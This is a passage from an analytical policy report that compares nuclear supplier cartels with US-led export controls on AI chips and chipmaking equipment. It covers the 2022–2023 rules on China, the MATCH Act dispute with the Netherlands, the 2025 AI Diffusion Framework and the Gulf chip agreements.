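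| Period | Great powers | States that acquired nuclear weapons | Of these, helped by the nuclear market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–74 | Two, in intense rivalry | 7 | 5 |
| 1975–90 | Two, in milder rivalry | 2 | 2 |
| 1991–2014 | One | 1 | 1 |

South Africa gave up its weapons in the last period, so that period ended with the same number of nuclear powers as it began with. The pattern fits the theory, but the numbers are very small. The first period includes the United States and Britain, which did not get the bomb through the market. Without them, the average falls from one new nuclear power every six years in the first period to one every eight between 1975 and 1990. A single extra case between 1975 and 1990 would have eliminated that fall.

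The trade data are better evidence of whether the Nuclear Suppliers Group worked than the number of nuclear powers, because other things may also have kept countries from building bombs. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply after the group began work in 1975, and most later sales were of reactors under safeguards, which is what a cartel should achieve.

Gheorghe perhaps makes the cartel sound tighter than it was. In the theory, one member's objection stops a sale, but members of the real group may consult and then sell anyway. The publisher's summary of Gheorghe's book *Market of Doom* says Iraq ran into a coordinated wall of suppliers, but Iraq bought enough dual-use equipment abroad to build a secret programme. The book warns that the conditions of the early Cold War are returning as the number of great powers grows. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for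 Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* concludes that rivalry among the United States, China and Russia is eroding the cooperation that non-proliferation has depended on.

### Whether suppliers decide who gets the bomb

Controls on supply can work only if foreign help makes a real difference to the buyer. Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) studied sensitive nuclear assistance, such as enriched uranium, enrichment and reprocessing plants, or a weapon design. Such help lets a country skip design stages, learn from experienced engineers and save money. It can also bring the country close to a bomb before other governments have time to object. Israel had one small research reactor in 1958, received French help until 1965 and assembled its first weapon by 1967. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and then China for similar help, but both refused, and it never built a bomb.

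Kroenig's statistical analysis covers 1945 to 2000 and controls for other reasons a country might want or be able to build nuclear weapons. Countries that received sensitive nuclear assistance were more likely to acquire the weapons, and so were countries above a certain level of industrial development. Such help could speed up a programme, but only three of the nine countries that got the bomb in those years, Israel, China and Pakistan, had received it.

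Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, went further and argued that even ordinary civilian nuclear cooperation raises the risk of proliferation. The paper examined more than 2,000 bilateral agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that countries that received civilian help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they faced security threats. This held even when the help was training scientists or supplying research reactors. Kroenig and other scholars responded in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010).

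Any such comparison is difficult because countries do not receive nuclear help at random. A government that already wants the option of a bomb has more reason to sign a civilian agreement, so the agreement may result from that interest rather than cause it. Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) raises a further objection. Civilian programmes improve a country's technical skills, but they also make a secret weapons programme easier to detect and give the country more to lose from sanctions. If Miller is right, a supplier can have more influence over a buyer by selling than by refusing.

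R. Scott Kemp doubts that denial does much good. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp thinks policymakers wrongly believe that a country's ability to build nuclear weapons depends on what it can import, except in a few advanced industrial nations. Lisa Langdon Koch takes a position between Kemp's and Kroenig's in *Frustration and Delay* (2019). Koch argues that export controls alone rarely stopped a determined government, but slowed its programme and gave its leaders more time to change their minds. Delay is a modest goal, but it fits the record better than complete success or complete failure. Pakistan, for example, got its centrifuges working despite the controls but had to buy parts piecemeal.

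These scholars also disagree about why suppliers sell. Gheorghe thinks most sellers care chiefly about market share. Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, finds that strategy better explains sensitive nuclear assistance, for which some suppliers charged little or nothing. States are more likely to assist a country with which they share an enemy, and less likely to do so if they are much more powerful than the recipient or are vulnerable to superpower pressure. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009) reaches a similar conclusion about civilian nuclear agreements, which suppliers used to strengthen allies, enemies of their enemies and, if they were democracies themselves, other democracies.

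Both motives may be real, since Gheorghe counts all reactor and fuel-plant sales while Kroenig studies only the most dangerous transfers. Strategic motives are harder for a supplier group to deal with, though, because a government that can compensate a firm for a lost order cannot easily compensate an ally that wants to arm a friendly state. In the supplier model, a strategic gain of 3 from the sale would raise D from 16 to 19. Without a security benefit from restraint, the threshold for L = 1 would rise from 0.75 to about 0.82.

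### What nuclear data cannot show about AI

The most important difference between nuclear and AI exports is what buyers want. Suppliers can sustain the regime Coe and Vaynman describe because most countries would rather forgo the bomb if their neighbours do too. Hardly any government feels that way about AI. Suppliers would have to win over a majority by offering access, and the buyer's condition suggests that they might have to offer a lot. "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by O'Keefe that Hatz reviews, tries to combine a grand bargain with a cartel. Its members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits widely and together restrict essential inputs to countries that stayed out.

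The United States and the Soviet Union both supplied nuclear technology and both wanted to limit its spread, whereas China is the main target of the AI controls. Macdonald asks, in a review in Maddux and Macdonald, whether China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did, and whether the United States could carry the burden alone. Coe and Vaynman's theory doesn't answer these questions, because they built it for two superpowers that cooperate.

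Gheorghe's theory predicts weak controls when rivalry is intense, but that may not apply to AI exports. Nuclear suppliers belonged to both Cold War blocs, while most of the hard-to-replace AI hardware comes from the United States and its partners. CoCom's members were also all on one side, and its controls were strictest during the Korean War, when rivalry was intense. Rivalry may therefore unite suppliers who are all on one side, even if it divides a group that includes both rivals.

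The nuclear data are also a poor guide to leakage. Gheorghe counted sales of whole facilities, left out the trade in parts, and treated countries rather than companies as the suppliers, because firms need official permission to export nuclear technology. A large reactor is difficult to sell in secret, but chips, rented computing power and copied model weights can reach a buyer through companies or individuals without any government's approval. Scholars can also roughly agree on the year a country got the bomb, while no comparable event marks when a country has acquired dangerous AI.

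Time may work against AI controls more than it did against nuclear ones. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, an economic model from the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) observes that an AI capability becomes cheaper to reproduce once someone has demonstrated it, because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More and more actors therefore find the capability worth acquiring, even if the controls stay the same. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the number of spoilers keeps growing. Sytsma concludes that export controls and restrictions on cloud access can delay the spread of a capability but may not contain it permanently. The length of the delay depends partly on how fast enforcement costs rise as the number of actors to watch increases. Sytsma recommends using the delay to build defences and to control the other inputs needed to turn an AI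 model into a weapon.

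## From chip controls on China to a rule for the whole world, 2022 to May 2025

The United States began restricting AI chip exports to slow China. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, required licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make advanced chips. No multilateral control list covered these goods, so the United States acted first and looked for partners afterwards. In January 2025 it issued a rule that covered buyers in every country.

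### What China could no longer buy

Under the 2022 chip rule, an exporter needed a licence only for a chip that met two tests. For the first, which measured processing, BIS multiplied the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on, and set the threshold at 4,800. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. The second test measured how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters because developers train a model on thousands of chips at once. The threshold was 600 gigabytes a second, the same as the A100's speed.

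Nvidia made the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with the same processing power but slower links between chips, which it could sell to China without a licence. BIS later judged that such chips gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study of what each allied government can legally control. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used H800s to train its R1 model, which alarmed American investors in January 2025. Nvidia had sold those chips legally, so R1 is weak evidence that a chip ban cannot work.

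In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test. Any chip scoring 4,800 or more now needed a licence. So did any chip scoring at least 1,600 with a performance density (its score divided by its area in square millimetres) of 5.92 or higher. The density test was meant to stop designers from splitting a powerful chip into several small ones and joining them again. For example, a chip of 300 square millimetres that scores 2,400 has a density of 8 and needs a licence.

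| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence for China under the 2022 tests | Under the 2023 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the 2023 limits, including the lower limits above which an exporter only had to notify the government. The chip was slow for training but had fast memory, which made it good at running finished models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 too. The 2023 rules also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, because officials feared that chips would pass through them to China.

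For equipment, BIS looked at what a Chinese factory made. An exporter needed a licence for almost anything going to a plant that produced one of three kinds of advanced chip:

- processors of the 16-nanometre generation or finer
- working memory (DRAM) of 18 nanometres or finer
- storage memory (NAND) with 128 or more layers

BIS had reserved such end-use rules for weapons of mass destruction and a few military uses. It now also required American citizens and companies to get a licence before helping an advanced Chinese plant in any way, even with wholly foreign goods. Within days ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

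The foreign direct product rule extended the controls to foreign chipmakers such as TSMC. It was less effective against foreign equipment makers. Chinese factories could still buy their machines, and according to CSIS they also obtained controlled American components and spare parts through foreign companies.

### The Netherlands and Japan join

An American official told Reuters after the October 2022 announcement that the controls would lose effectiveness over time if other countries did not join. The Netherlands and Japan mattered most. In January 2023 the three governments reportedly reached an unpublished agreement, and both allies announced their own controls within months.

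The Dutch government had already kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China. In June 2023 it added a licence requirement for the more advanced immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. These use a longer wavelength than EUV and put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. A factory can make quite advanced chips with them if it exposes each layer several times. Japan's controls took effect in July 2023. According to the market research firm TrendForce, they cover 23 categories of equipment for lithography, etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection.

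The Netherlands and Japan each put types of machine on a national list and left officials to decide each application, rather than copying the American rules. Neither named China as the target. The Dutch relied on Article 9 of the European Union's dual-use regulation, which allows a member state to control unlisted goods on grounds of public security or human rights. Japan used a foreign trade law from 1949. Because each government decides on its own licences, it can be stricter or more lenient than Washington without changing the rules.

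China had most of a year to buy chipmaking machines before the allied controls started. In the third quarter of 2023 Chinese customers accounted for 46 per cent of ASML's machine sales, far above their usual share, partly because they wanted deliveries while they could still get them. A sales ban does not affect machines already installed, so these purchases probably weakened the suppliers' controls more than any later smuggling of equipment could.

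The allies also had to consider retaliation. China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned that his country "won't just swallow this". By CSIS's count, China has passed at least five laws since 2020 that strengthen its economic weapons. It can now apply export controls to a named country or to goods outside its borders. No allied government has equally broad powers.

### South Korea, Taiwan and the limits of allied law

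South Korea did not adopt matching equipment controls in 2023. Samsung and SK Hynix make a large part of their memory chips in China, so a strict American rule would have hurt them as much as their Chinese competitors. Washington gave them a one-year exemption in October 2022 and made it open-ended a year later. In 2025 it replaced the exemption with annual approvals, which let it change the terms each year.

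Taiwan's government mostly relied on TSMC to follow American rules. The government already had special controls on selling some chipmaking equipment to China, so CSIS treats Taiwan as a partial exception among allies that have no China-wide controls. When CSIS wrote its study, no allied government had publicly restricted sales to named Chinese chip or AI companies. Taiwan did so in June 2025 by adding Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to its list of restricted buyers.

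CSIS finds several gaps in allied law. None of the allies has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, so the Netherlands cannot control a machine made elsewhere with Dutch parts the way the United States can control one made with American parts. The European Union and its members have no list of restricted foreign buyers, so they must use sanctions law to restrict a particular company. Japan has a list, but it covers only organisations linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Allied catch-all rules have similar limits, so they do not obviously cover a commercial factory making phone processors.

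These gaps are only part of the explanation, because the Dutch and Japanese measures show that governments can list new equipment under existing law when they want to. CSIS concludes that willingness and enforcement staff matter as well as legal powers. That seems right, and it makes the problem harder for Washington, because governments that gain the missing powers may still not want to use them.

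In December 2024 BIS combined threat and reward. It added 140 companies to its list of restricted buyers and extended its authority to foreign chipmaking equipment containing any American chip. Its definition of an American chip included any chip made with American machines, so it covered practically every chip in the world. But BIS exempted the Netherlands and Japan because they were "capable of imposing such controls themselves", a phrase quoted in Capstone's *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*. It did not exempt South Korea. The same package restricted high-bandwidth memory, so Samsung could need an American licence to sell its Korean-made memory to China.

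### The dispute over servicing, to December 2026

The exemption left a large difference between American and allied firms in servicing equipment. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron may service equipment in advanced Chinese factories, even if they could no longer sell the same machine, while the American toolmakers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials may not. American companies thus lost business to allied competitors, as their predecessors had under CoCom when Washington kept a longer list of controlled goods than its allies.

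Servicing also matters for security. According to the *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) from the Vandenberg Coalition, which supports tougher controls, China has imported hundreds of Dutch immersion machines that need constant attention from ASML. A ban on servicing would be the closest a supplier could come to revoking hardware it has already delivered. Nobody has shown how quickly a ban would hurt Chinese factories, and they would have a strong reason to learn to do the repairs themselves.

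On 2 April 2026 a bipartisan group in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, to close the gap. Its Senate sponsors, Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim, wanted to keep China from buying "chokepoint" equipment it could not build itself, according to *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), from Ricketts' office. American agencies would have 60 days to list the equipment and factories the law covered, Tom's Hardware reported. The Commerce Department would then have 150 days to negotiate equivalent controls with the allies. If the talks failed, BIS would have to extend American authority to all allied chipmaking tools built with American technology, according to *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), a summary by FDD Action, a lobbying group that endorsed the bill.

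Capstone, a consultancy, notes that earlier extraterritorial rules on equipment were narrower and never covered whole categories of machine regardless of what the buyer would make. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* calls the idea that Washington can align its allies' controls "politically ambitious and operationally ambiguous". The bill would also leave officials less room to avoid a quarrel than presidents had under the Battle Act, which allowed waivers.

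NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) reported in June that Dutch ministers had gone to Washington twice within a short period to argue against the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a version, and despite the lobbying, senators planned by mid-July to put the MATCH Act and two other chip bills into the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report on the Office of Senator Banks' website. Defence bills nearly always pass, so this greatly improved the MATCH Act's chances.

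The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". Quell (2026) reported in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* that Sjoerdsma thought the US bill could end ASML's business in China completely. ASML expected about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China. A fifth of its record third-quarter sales of €11.7 billion would be about €2.3 billion, though demand from AI chipmakers elsewhere was growing fast enough to offset part of the loss.

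Four days later, at a meeting of EU trade ministers, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch. Germany had its own interest, because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and that European controls had "no leakage", according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's summary of a Politico report. Šefčovič may have been right about leakage, but the Americans' main complaint was about sales and repairs that Dutch law permits.

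The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported on 5 December that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, had called the bill "extremely unwise" while visiting President Macron in Paris, and had then announced a direct appeal to Congress. Congress had not passed the bill by that date. However, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that on 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had signalled support for stronger chip restrictions in the defence bill for the first time.

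The dispute resembles the 1982 quarrel over the Siberian pipeline. Washington has a better case now in one respect, because American toolmakers are already subject to the ban that the bill would impose on others, whereas Reagan let American farmers keep selling grain to the Soviet Union. But in December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a chip far more powerful than the H20, so a Dutch minister can fairly ask why ASML should stop repairing its machines there.

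### Three groups of countries

BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Unlike the equipment disputes, which were about a few suppliers, the framework was mainly about buyers. It created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips, as the law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* explains, and then relaxed it to different degrees for different countries. The computer tiers of the 1990s had worked in much the same way, but they limited the speed of each machine rather than the total a country could buy.

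Eighteen countries and territories could buy chips almost freely: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect a refusal. All other countries fell between these two groups, including India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Yemen.

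CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* suggests that Washington chose the favoured countries for the quality of their re-export controls as well as their loyalty. That would explain why it left out Poland and the Baltic states, which strongly supported American policy on Ukraine. South Korea and Taiwan had moved up from the second tier of the 1996 computer controls to the favoured group, while Portugal, Greece, Switzerland, Turkey and Mexico had dropped from the first tier to the middle group. The rule also divided the European Union, with ten members in the favoured group and seventeen in the middle.

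### The caps and the ways around them

BIS capped each middle-group country at a total of 790 million units of processing performance through 2027, using the same score as in the China controls. An H100 scores about 15,830, so the cap equaled 49,901 H100s. A country that used up its allowance in 2025 could get no more under the cap until after 2027, though buyers and governments had several ways to get more.

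| Route | Who could use it | Limit in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small purchases | Any middle-group buyer, without a licence but with notice to BIS | 1,699, outside the national cap |
| Country allocation | All other buyers in a middle-group country | 49,901 through 2027 |
| Government agreement | A country that aligned its export controls and security rules with Washington's | About 100,000 |
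| National Validated End User | An approved company from a middle-group country | About 100,000 by the end of 2025, 270,000 by 2026 and 320,000 by 2027 |
| Universal Validated End User | An approved company from the United States or a favoured country | No fixed number, but limits on location |

The last route would let large cloud companies build data centres in most of the world with a single approval, provided they kept at least 75 per cent of their AI compute in the United States and the favoured countries and no more than 7 per cent in any single middle-group country. American companies also had to keep half in the United States. These shares were close to the industry's existing distribution, so the limits would mainly have kept future growth in the same places. CSIS cites data from the research firm SemiAnalysis that put over half of AI data centre capacity in the United States and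 more than three quarters in the favoured group as a whole.

Companies had to meet 19 requirements to qualify, including staff vetting, reports on installed chips, secure transport and protection of model weights. A middle-group company also had to show that it was removing Chinese suppliers from its operations, which could be the most expensive condition for a firm that had built its network with cheap Chinese equipment. BIS strongly encouraged middle-group companies to get an assurance from their government before applying. Four American departments would review the application.

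The cap was less severe in 2025 than it would have been later. CSIS compares it with the 25,000 A100s that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Those chips have a combined processing score of about 125 million, and a country's allowance was more than six times that. CSIS also calculates that the allowance would cover only about 22,000 of Nvidia's next chip, the B200, or 13,000 of the later GB300, though these would do the same amount of work as a larger number of older chips. A country limited by the cap would have fallen behind because other countries' totals would have kept growing.

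The stated aim, according to CSIS, was to keep the middle group at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule put at 10²⁶ training operations. A cap of 49,901 chips could not have done that alone. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers often get around 40 per cent of that. At that rate, all the chips together would do about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ in about 58 days. No country was likely to put every chip it owned into one training run, but a determined government could have done so with an approved national company.

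The cap was far tighter for a country that rents out data centres. Malaysia's capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, and nearly half of that was suited to Nvidia's best chips. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts with its cooling and networking, the national allowance would have used 70 megawatts, or 2 per cent of the planned total. Approved American cloud companies could have built more, but only within their own 7 per cent limits. Oracle, which planned to invest 6.5 billion dollars in Malaysia, would probably have exceeded its limit.

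### A control on closed weights

The framework also put model weights on the American control list for the first time. The new entry covered closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the figure CSIS gives for GPT-4. Developers would need a licence to send these weights to most of the world, though companies from favoured countries could transfer them among themselves. Customers elsewhere could still use the models over the internet, because the control did not cover the models' output.

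BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to weights. A company outside the United States that trained a model of this size on controlled American chips could therefore need the US government's permission to export the model. Nearly all advanced chips fell under American rules, so few developers could have avoided the requirement by moving abroad.

The rule was meant to stop China from stealing model weights, but it exempted open-weight models of any size. This could have led middle-group developers to publish their weights to escape the control. CSIS warned that the exemption would encourage countries to build on open models, of which China was the most active supplier.

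### Would it have worked?

American officials had already seen chips reach China through third countries. The best argument for the framework was that it could limit this without relying on catching smugglers one at a time. If few countries had more chips than they could use, there would be fewer to divert, and inspectors could concentrate on a limited number of approved data centres. The old rules gave an honest buyer in Malaysia or India no particular reason to accept checks, but the framework offered several times more chips to a company that secured its data centre.

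Some buyers might have gained. The Gulf states had needed a licence for any advanced chip since October 2023, and the framework would have let them buy small quantities without one and given them a published process for buying more. CSIS expected the United Arab Emirates, which had spent months negotiating with Washington over chips, to welcome the clarity. The same terms were a loss for Malaysia and Poland, which had previously bought chips without a licence.

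The cap reduced the value of access, A, in the buyer's condition pA − K ≥ O, while the security rules and the break with Chinese suppliers raised the cost, K. With the earlier illustrative figures of A = 100, K = 20 and O = 50, a buyer needed a 70 per cent chance of lasting access. If a cap cut A to 80, the buyer would need an 87.5 per cent chance. A country that expected to grow quickly had the most to lose from the cap and so the most reason to look elsewhere.

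It would have found little hardware there. CSIS thought Huawei was one to two generations behind Nvidia and could not replace it in the short term. CSIS worried more that middle-group countries would gradually work together to build less advanced chips and models that left them independent of both Washington and Beijing. These countries had tolerated the controls while they were aimed at China, but now they could see the same methods applied to themselves. They were being told, in CSIS's phrase, "You are not allowed to try", rather than that they were unlikely to win.

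### Objections from governments and companies

The European Commission objected on the day of publication. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, and Šefčovič said they were concerned about limits on some member states and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. A cap on chips for Poland but not for Germany would also have been awkward to enforce inside the single market.

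Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, protested against his country's place in the middle tier, and Swiss officials raised their country's classification with Washington. Both governments wanted a higher tier, but neither rejected the idea of controls or threatened to buy from China, which suggests that the tiers gave Washington some leverage even as they caused offence.

Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice-president for government affairs, called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and argued that it would weaken American competitiveness without improving security. Nvidia had an interest in selling as many chips as possible. Oracle's Ken Glueck published a series of critical posts for similar reasons.

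Nvidia had rejected both the framework's security standards and its numerical caps on middle-group countries. In February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to keep the standards but remove the caps, arguing that customers who doubted their future supply would turn to China. The AI developer Anthropic supported the rule and in April proposed tightening it by allowing fewer chips to be exported without a licence. It also proposed letting middle-group countries with secure data centres obtain more chips through agreements with Washington. Cloud companies and model developers could accept the security rules because they already followed most of them, and they had less to lose than Nvidia from fewer chip sales to their rivals.

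### Rescission

The framework took legal effect on publication, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave companies 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of it, and a full year for some security requirements. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement. The agency's reasons were that the rule would have burdened American companies and had damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-class.

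No country reached its cap, so the episode does not show whether caps would have reduced smuggling or whether buyers would have turned to Huawei. Protests in the first four months are poor evidence on either point, because governments had strong reason to complain loudly while a new administration was deciding what to keep, and companies could claim severe harm without having to prove it.

Buyers could learn something from these four months about p, the chance that terms of access will last. One administration set a country's allowance through 2027, and the next abandoned it before the first deadline. A Malaysian company that had started replacing Chinese equipment to qualify would have spent the money for nothing. This change favoured most buyers, but it also showed that a published American rule could guarantee little.

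Under the older rules, which remained in force, Poland, India and Malaysia could again buy chips without a national limit, while Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates once more needed a licence for each large purchase. Trump arrived in the Gulf on the day of the announcement, and both governments were ready to negotiate.

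## Chip deals and the Pax Silica partnership, May 2025 to June 2026

After dropping the diffusion framework, the Trump administration negotiated with buyers one at a time. In July 2026 American regulations still contained the framework's requirement for a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, but BIS enforced it only for some destinations and buyers. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists these as countries in three American risk categories, and companies operating anywhere that have a headquarters or parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Mondaq reports that in May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary even in Singapore or Malaysia.

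The Gulf states were among the buyers that still needed licences, and they had money to offer for them.

### The Emirati agreement

On 15 May 2025 President Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates unveiled plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of capacity, more than Malaysia expected all its data centres to have in 2027. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42, the Emirates' leading AI company, would build the campus and run it with American partners, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre. Only large American cloud companies and other approved providers could use the computing power. The two governments would also strengthen know-your-customer checks, which require providers to find out who is actually renting their chips.

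In return, the Emirates agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the agreement, they also promised to bring their security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. The deal supported an earlier Emirati pledge to invest 1.4 trillion dollars in the United States over ten years. That averages 140 billion a year, four times the White House's figure of 35 billion for all Emirati direct investment there in 2023. The pledge is best read as a statement of intent. The promise to match data centres is more useful to Washington, because officials can compare the data centres in the two countries.

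The Emirates also agreed to remove Huawei equipment, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), a critical Chinese analysis of American policy. Leicht's *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, an essay that mostly favours such exports, adds that the deal obliges them not to switch to Chinese alternatives. Replacing equipment raises K, the cost of the conditions in the buyer's decision. It also lowers O, the outside option, because a country that has removed its Huawei equipment cannot quickly go back to it.

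The first large approval for G42 took six months. In November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce authorised G42 and the Saudi company HUMAIN to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Each company's limit was about 2.7 times the roughly 13,000 that the diffusion framework's basic allowance would have given a whole country through 2027. The Middle East Institute (2026), a Washington research organisation, described the approvals as part of a wider "compute diplomacy" and thought they set a regulatory precedent.

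In July 2026 the United States went much further and let the Emirati government, including its armed forces, receive AI chips without a licence. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the exemption also covered G42, its subsidiary Core42, and American companies operating in the country, such as Amazon and xAI. Everyone who uses the chips must be on the approved list, and other Emirati companies still need a licence. G42 and Core42 must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their status. This condition is unusual for a national AI champion because it would bring the company directly under American law.

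The new rule cites the Emirates' export controls as one reason for the change. In this respect it resembles section 5(k), which rewarded neutral countries for adopting controls like CoCom's. But the rule also cites Emirati help against Iran, and Freifeld connects the decision to the country's growing role in Washington's Iran strategy. A buyer without that strategic value could adopt equally good controls and get less in return, as NPT members found when India, which had not joined the treaty, received its nuclear waiver.

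Only a small part of the planned campus is complete. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December that two buildings were complete for the first 200 megawatts, or 4 per cent of the planned total. If a GB300 needs about 2 kilowatts with its cooling and networking, the buildings could hold about 100,000 chips. The rest of the campus may not follow the original plan. Iran had named it as a target, and in September *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cited a Reuters report that the Emirates would spread the project over smaller, hardened sites. Spreading out the chips should make them safer from missiles, but it would give inspectors more places to visit.

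### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia pledged to invest 600 billion dollars in the United States in May 2025. It raised the figure to almost 1 trillion in November, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington and the two governments signed an AI memorandum. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the Saudi agreements says that the memorandum gives the kingdom access to leading American systems while protecting the technology from "foreign influence". The fact sheet does not mention China or Huawei, so the public Saudi terms are vaguer than the Emirati ones. The visit also produced a defence agreement, approval for future deliveries of F-35 fighters and progress on nuclear energy. Because the package covered so much, nobody outside the talks can tell how much Saudi Arabia offered in exchange for the chips.

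HUMAIN and Nvidia planned to install up to 600,000 of Nvidia's latest products over three years, some of them in the United States, according to Newswav's *Saudi AI firm Humain signs major Nvidia chip deal after US approval*. The first American approval covered about 6 per cent of that number. HUMAIN's most recent expansion, announced in October 2026, is also modest. It would add 84 megawatts of Nvidia computing capacity, enough for about 42,000 GB300s at the same assumed 2 kilowatts each. An unnamed American customer will take 50 megawatts of this, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

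American companies will get an even larger share in Qatar. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement under which Washington will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Qatar's national AI company can have 100,000 of them, and American operators of data centres in Qatar 200,000. The conditions cover physical security, remote access and customer checks, as in the earlier Gulf deals.

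This division suits the United States because American companies decide who may use most of the chips and can close an account without having to recover any hardware. The host country gets investment and local computing power, but it would keep less of that computing power after a dispute than if it had bought all the chips itself. Gulf governments apparently still prefer this to waiting for a Chinese supplier that cannot yet deliver in quantity.

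### A worldwide rule that lasted eight days in public

BIS officials also considered applying similar terms to every country. On 5 March 2026 Bloomberg reported on a draft rule that would base licence conditions on how much computing power a company wanted to buy. Fudan University's analysis describes three levels.

| Size of purchase | What the draft would have required |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 GB300s | A simplified exemption, probably with customer checks |
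| More than 1,000 | Approval from Washington before the exporter applied for a licence |
| More than 200,000 for one company | Security assurances from the host government and matching investment in American AI |

Fudan expected buyers at the middle level to have to disclose their customers and business plans, and thought American officials might claim a right to inspect data centres. It warned that a European data centre could become an American "enclave". Fudan, a university in the country that the controls target, inferred this from leaked information and existing BIS practice. Still, a European cloud company would have had good reason to worry about showing Washington its customer list.

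The draft was looser than the diffusion framework in some ways. CSIS equates 1,000 GB300s with about 3,800 H100s, more than twice the 1,699 that the framework let a buyer in the middle group purchase without a licence. The framework also capped what a country could buy, whereas the draft apparently had no fixed cap. A rich buyer could keep buying chips if its government gave assurances and it invested enough in the United States. But the draft would have applied to close allies, which the framework had largely exempted.

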